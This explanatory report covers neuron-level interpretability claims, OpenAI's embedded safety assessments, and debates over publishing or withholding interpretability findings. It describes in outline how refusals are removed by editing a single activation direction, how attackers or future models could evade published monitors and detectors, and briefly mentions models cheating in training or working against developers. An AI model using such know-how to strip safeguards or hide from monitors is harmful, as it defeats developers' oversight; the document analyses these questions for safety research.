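| Model | Unit | Earlier share readable | Cammarata's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Neurons | Almost none | 99–100% with a newer design |
| GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 1.7% (2023) | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Poles | – | About 90% |

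The figures for GPT-2 XL come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The newer figure is based on a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons, so sampling error could shift it by about four percentage points. The definition of "readable" adds more uncertainty than that, because it changed along with the tools. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two numbers describe different models.

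Counting poles also produces a higher figure than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even then, the neuron may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata estimates that about 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that nobody yet understands another 2% to 4%.

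thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were the most enthusiastic, while specialists in the field thought the work was fine. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several examples still mixed concepts.

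Nanda's other objection, in Hindustan Times, matters more for safety. Even if people know what each neuron does, they may not know what a combination of neurons does. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, form part of a plan to take over the world. People can therefore understand a model well enough to change it but not well enough to certify it. Cammarata expects this gap to narrow as researchers explain more of a network, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and this part of it highly speculative.

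### Tests of the claim

On 10 November Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that few neurons matter at once, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do, and that those descriptions help predict when the neurons will be active.

To test sparsity, they kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and measured how much the model's prediction error, or loss, increased. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, called experts. Keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%.

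inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model is so much bigger that it needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. The falling share supports the idea that large models use their neurons sparingly, while the rising number means more work for anyone who wants to explain a decision completely. Neither figure measures whether the neurons are readable.

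*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If changing a model's behaviour also usually takes many neurons, a company may find it much easier to read a model through its neurons than to control it by adjusting one or two.

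### Why a frontier developer would want it

A developer that could read neurons directly would not need to train an SAE for every layer or wonder what the SAEs missed. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, the size at which building a second network to interpret the model is most expensive.

OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to look inside its models. Developers currently learn a lot about an agent from its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a task. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that a model can think for longer before writing each token of those notes. This seems to make models more capable, but it may make their reasoning harder to follow. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had raised this concern.

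Better tools for reading activations could recover some of the information that the notes no longer reveal. That would improve safety, but it could also indirectly help capabilities by making a company more willing to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. No published evidence shows that OpenAI made the change with interpretability in mind.

Hyperdimensional describes the field's goal as steering models to be "more performant, reliable, and aligned", which covers both capability and safety. A company debugging a failed training run wants to know both why the model stopped improving and why it cheated. If Cammarata is right, both questions would become easier to answer together. They would also become easier for anyone who downloads an open-weight model, since having the weights gives access to the neurons.

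### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from Goodfire and three organisations that evaluate AI systems for risks (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) would work inside OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse models during training, find causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct them.

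This work differs from an inspector's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by contrast, will test four specific claims about whether models work against their developers and publish two reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four because they promise "deep access" without defining it.

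Critics also say the whole programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but agrees the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

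For most interpretability work, access to activations matters more than access to messages, so Goodfire may be less hampered than the others, but it has a commercial conflict of interest. OpenAI, its host, had reportedly offered to buy it a few months earlier, and is the kind of customer Goodfire's managers hoped to gain by staying independent. Even with OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, Goodfire would still have reason to avoid embarrassing a potential customer. This matters little for debugging, where both companies want to find the fault, but it matters a great deal if the public is meant to rely on Goodfire's judgement that a model is safe.

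## What researchers, laboratories and platforms publish or withhold

Goodfire will publish only some of what it learns inside OpenAI. Anyone who studies a model's internals also has to decide how much to release and to whom. AI researchers have taken many of their ideas about this from computer security, where people have long argued over when to reveal a flaw that criminals could use.

### Attackers, defenders and patches

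In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

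Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the lessons of software security to AI without checking that they fit. They ask whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the finding anyway or can't use it, so publication most helps those skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Defenders benefit if someone can turn the finding into a fix that is cheap and easy to distribute.

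Publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, one building at a time. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge favours attackers even more, because the design doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

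Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is also hard to fix because it exploits social habits, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People find it useful to recognise callers by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade a public detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

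Open-weight models make the problem worse, because a developer can't recall the copies people already have, and someone who has removed a model's refusals won't want to install a patch that restores them.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse. They left out the wider benefits of open science and harms that need no attacker, such as unemployment. Their analysis is therefore of little use for assessing a finding that only makes models cheaper or more capable.

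### Deciding one result at a time

In their 2023 framework, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways an interpretability result can advance capabilities. It can improve a model directly, inspire a new design (as work on induction heads did for H3), or help engineers test changes faster. They recommend that researchers weigh this potential against the benefit to alignment before deciding whom to share the result with.

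Researchers can share a result with a few trusted colleagues in a private document, with a wider audience on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment, or more widely still through public preprint servers and major conferences. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend starting with trusted colleagues if a result could substantially advance capabilities, and publishing widely if it couldn't. But researchers cannot fully control who reads a post. For example, some of Neel Nanda's work circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

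Hobbhahn and Chan advise the most caution in publishing foundational insights into how networks work, and very little in publishing another example of a known kind of mechanism. They recommend caution by default because nobody can take back a publication, but they tell beginners not to worry about their first projects.

Hobbhahn and Chan also mention that developers may train against published methods for detecting deception, a danger that does not depend on making models more capable. They therefore want researchers to keep some tests in reserve, as McGrath later proposed for Goodfire's tools, although they otherwise treat detection methods as fairly safe to publish.

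### The refusal direction and the attention sink

Whether a framework favours publishing a finding depends heavily on which harms it covers. Hobbhahn and Chan, for example, compare a finding's benefits for alignment with its effect on capabilities. Their comparison favours wide publication of the finding that refusal largely depends on one direction in a model's activations. Removing the direction did not make models more capable, and the finding helped researchers understand safety training and design defences. But the comparison omits misuse by people who download a model, which is the main danger of this finding.

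Shevlane and Dafoe's approach covers misuse, but it also leaves unclear whether Arditi and colleagues should have published their paper. The paper gave skilled attackers little, since they could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and Arditi and colleagues defended publication on similar grounds. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject that defence, because they think researchers should disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to what others have published.

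A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that removing a model's refusals costs $200, and ten groups in turn each publish a method that is 20% cheaper than the last. Every group can truthfully say that it changed little, but the cost falls to

$200 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $21.

Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make. This works well when a field can agree on a rule, but it is less persuasive to a researcher acting alone, because the cost still falls to about $27 if the other nine groups publish anyway.

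Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that when a paper is published without code, other people often make its method easier to use. That happened here when an automated tool for removing refusals appeared more than a year after the finding, and the production of altered models rose sharply. Withholding the code would probably not have prevented this. The method subtracts one average from another and edits the weights to match, so a competent programmer could rebuild it from a short description.

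The discovery of attention sinks, the pattern in which many heads attend heavily to the first token, let engineers run models on very long texts with much less computation, but it did little for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan's comparison therefore suggests showing the finding to a few trusted people first. But before anyone had connected the pattern with the failure of models on long texts, it would have looked like a curiosity about attention, the kind of result they consider low in risk.

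If safety researchers had found the pattern first and kept it private, they might have delayed its use by only a few months. Xiao and colleagues wanted to make models more efficient, so they had no reason to follow a rule meant for people worried about capabilities. Evan Miller had also proposed a related change to attention in the same year.

The framework gives the least guidance on results that could greatly help both safety and capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a breakthrough in understanding superposition, which could make models much easier to read and perhaps ten times cheaper to run. They think a way of decoding the features of existing models would be safer to publish than a deep insight into transformers. Nanda thinks the problem is important enough to justify the risk of advancing capabilities. Nobody can calculate a discovery's ratio of benefit to harm before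 it is made, and afterwards the researchers may have only a few weeks to decide whether to publish it.

Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. This test would flag an unexplained trick for faster training, but not the attention-sink finding, which improved both understanding and efficiency.

### Written rules and reported practice

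Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its secrecy rules in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy uses "infohazard" to mean information that could hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as people. It classes every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to chosen groups, such as another safety organisation. Any employee can normally start a project as secret by asking. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

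Conjecture justifies these rules with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

Even if each person is 99% reliable, the chance is only 74%. The calculation assumes that each person's reliability is independent, but it shows why a trusted circle has to stay small.

Conjecture's policy gives five examples of information to protect, all about training networks faster. Employees should not even reveal that the company is interested in using a known technique for this purpose. Interpretability is not among the examples, but the policy would cover an interpretability finding that led to faster training. It would not cover a method for removing refusals, because it applies only to information about AGI capabilities.

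Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Carlini (2025), a security researcher, describes a similar division in *Career Update*, which he wrote as he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. As he understood it, Anthropic keeps its work on model training and products private but publishes safety research, because every company needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff but had not yet worked there, and he said he had received some special treatment.

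This division does not settle what to do with an interpretability finding that also improves training. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under considerable pressure to help with capabilities. Another thought the team chose its research directions almost entirely by itself, but neither offered evidence from inside the company.

Carlini left Google DeepMind partly because getting approval for papers had become much harder. He said he had published only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. A month later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of papers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

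Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a newspaper's account of DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the original transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some papers entirely. DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy but said it still shared much of its research.

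The reported motive was commercial. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes DeepMind's shift from its tradition of open research towards selling AI technology. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these articles draw on the same newspaper report, but Carlini's first-hand account supports the claim that approval had become harder to get.

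The reported embargo applies to strategically valuable papers on any subject. It did not stop DeepMind from publishing interpretability research. The company's researchers reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, and described their probes for Gemini in January 2026. Outsiders cannot tell which other papers the company delayed or changed.

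Conferences usually ask authors to discuss risks rather than to withhold results. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring a broader impact statement with each paper, which it later replaced with a checklist. Authors can meet this kind of requirement with a short passage, such as the one in which Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made removing a model's refusals marginally easier. By the time a paper is submitted, the work is complete and often already public.

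Few rules mention interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan's framework does, but it is advice that nobody enforces. Alibaba wrote restrictions specifically for Qwen-Scope, an interpretability tool, but they govern how people use the files, not whether to publish them. GitHub's policy on code that could help attackers depends on how directly the code supports an unlawful attack, so a tool for editing activations gets no special treatment.

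Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers work with a deployed model's developer to fix a failure before publishing a detailed analysis of it. Researchers can do this without a formal policy. It suits closed models, because one company controls every copy. The refusal direction, however, appeared in several companies' open-weight models. Early notice could have helped those companies train their next models differently, but not repair the copies already in use.

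### Positions on openness

Some researchers would publish almost everything. One, whom Hobbhahn and Chan identify only as Richard, ranks the danger of publishing interpretability research so low among things to worry about that he thinks objections to publishing probably come from moral rules rather than expected consequences. Carlini similarly thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because no single organisation can solve the problems in time.

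Others favour sharing results only within a trusted circle. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong discussion about H3, includes a suggestion to share such advances only with the alignment teams of leading AI companies and with outside researchers who would not pass them on to anyone working on capabilities. Lucius, who fears that real understanding could lead to large capability gains, wants safety organisations to start using confidentiality agreements now, even if these rest only on honour. He thinks that waiting to build trust until the results are dangerous would waste time.

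| Position | What researchers publish | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Open by default | Almost all interpretability research | Hardly anything remains private |
| Limited detail, as Barez and colleagues advise | Most research, without some details about safety-critical behaviour | The affected developer, before release |
| Staged release, as Hobbhahn and Chan advise | Results with low capability potential | A few trusted people and organisations at first |
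| Closure, as Soares proposes for a successful field | Little that reveals important insights | A community that promises not to use them for capabilities |

These positions are closer on present research than they appear. Soares did not think the field had reached dangerous insights in 2023, and Hobbhahn and Chan would publish most projects. The main disagreement is over whether researchers would recognise a dangerous result in time, and whether they could then keep it private.

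A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is the most recent of these statements. They describe how attackers could use a published account of a refusal mechanism to write requests that avoid triggering it. Attackers could likewise avoid activating the features a monitor watches if those features become public. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold some when warranted.

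Barez and colleagues reject restrictions on the field itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They treat dual use as a problem for those who deploy and evaluate the methods. They also suggest that developers test their systems against opponents who know exactly how the safeguards work. Publication is less likely to weaken a safeguard that passes such a test.

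This is a sensible position for most current work, but it leaves open how to tell when withholding is warranted. It also does not resolve a warning that Barez and colleagues give in the same survey, that sufficiently capable models may learn from published methods how to hide information from them. Publishing a detector allows outside scrutiny that makes it more reliable, but could also make it easier for a future model to evade. A researcher could publish the general method and keep the exact probe private. That would protect against a model or attacker that needs those details, but not against one that can work around the method as a whole.

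Casper and Nanda both focus on the earlier decision of which projects to pursue. Casper says that if a project would be too risky to publish, it is often better not to work on it, since private results can leak or be copied. He adds that people who do take on risky work should have no financial stake in the outcome. Nanda thinks the choice of projects and the culture of the field matter more than rules about publication, and he would regret a field that gave the most prestige to improving models. Choosing projects carefully avoids many secrets that would be hard to keep, but it doesn't help when a dangerous result comes as a surprise.

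### The costs of secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with the case for publishing. Alignment probably requires many people to combine their work, which is much harder if they can't read one another's results. Newcomers without connections need published papers to learn the subject and to get jobs or grants. Researchers also take more care when they expect others to check their work. A commenter on the post added that if the field stopped publishing, outsiders would assume the worst and potential recruits would look elsewhere.

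Withholding also makes software worse, 1a3orn argued, because a private package has fewer users to report its errors. The same is true of trained SAEs. Outsiders needed the public files to show that some released SAEs leave much of a model's activity unexplained. If a company had kept the same SAEs private and used them to certify a model, its mistakes would have been much harder to find.

Secrecy also leaves more power with the companies that already have the largest models. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open publication lets outsiders see some of the research inside laboratories, which they need to hold those laboratories accountable. Sharing a powerful method only with the alignment teams of leading companies would let outsiders see less. Those teams would also have to keep the method from colleagues in the same company, who are the people best placed to use it for capabilities.

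As the reports about Google DeepMind illustrate, a company can delay an embarrassing paper and a dangerous one through the same review, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. If the field came to accept safety as a reason not to publish, companies could cite it to withhold evidence that their tools don't work. Letting an outside reviewer read withheld papers would reduce this problem, but one more person would then know what the papers contain.

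Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies now keep private some research that they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas across the industry. This secrecy can delay safety research as well as other AI research, and it doesn't stop a company from using its own discoveries, though people who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome the slowdown.

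Conjecture warns its employees that not being able to discuss their work can take an emotional toll, particularly at a young company where colleagues provide most of their social life. It treats this partly as a security problem, because isolated or stressed people are more likely to reveal confidential information.

### Known cases of withholding

Organisations have openly withheld some products of interpretability research. Goodfire removed features it considered harmful from its public SAEs, and OpenAI described how it trained its GPT-4 SAE but kept the weights private. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons, since the dimensions of an SAE's weights reveal the size of the activation vectors in the model it was trained on. In both cases the public knew the files existed and roughly what they contained.

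There is no publicly confirmed case of an organisation suppressing an interpretability finding because it was too useful for capabilities or misuse. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company that hid its secret projects well would look much like one that had none. Conjecture, for example, tells employees that people outside a secret project should ideally not know what it is about, or even how many secret projects exist. It tells them to admit that it has a secrecy policy if asked directly, but says it is usually safer to avoid the question by talking about other work.

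Some withheld results would also be hard to classify. An engineer at a large developer might study attention patterns, find that a group of heads does nothing useful, and remove them from the next model. The company would probably treat the result as part of model training, which it keeps private anyway, and nobody would record it as withheld interpretability research. A former employee might reveal the work years later, or another group might publish the same finding and hear that the company already knew.
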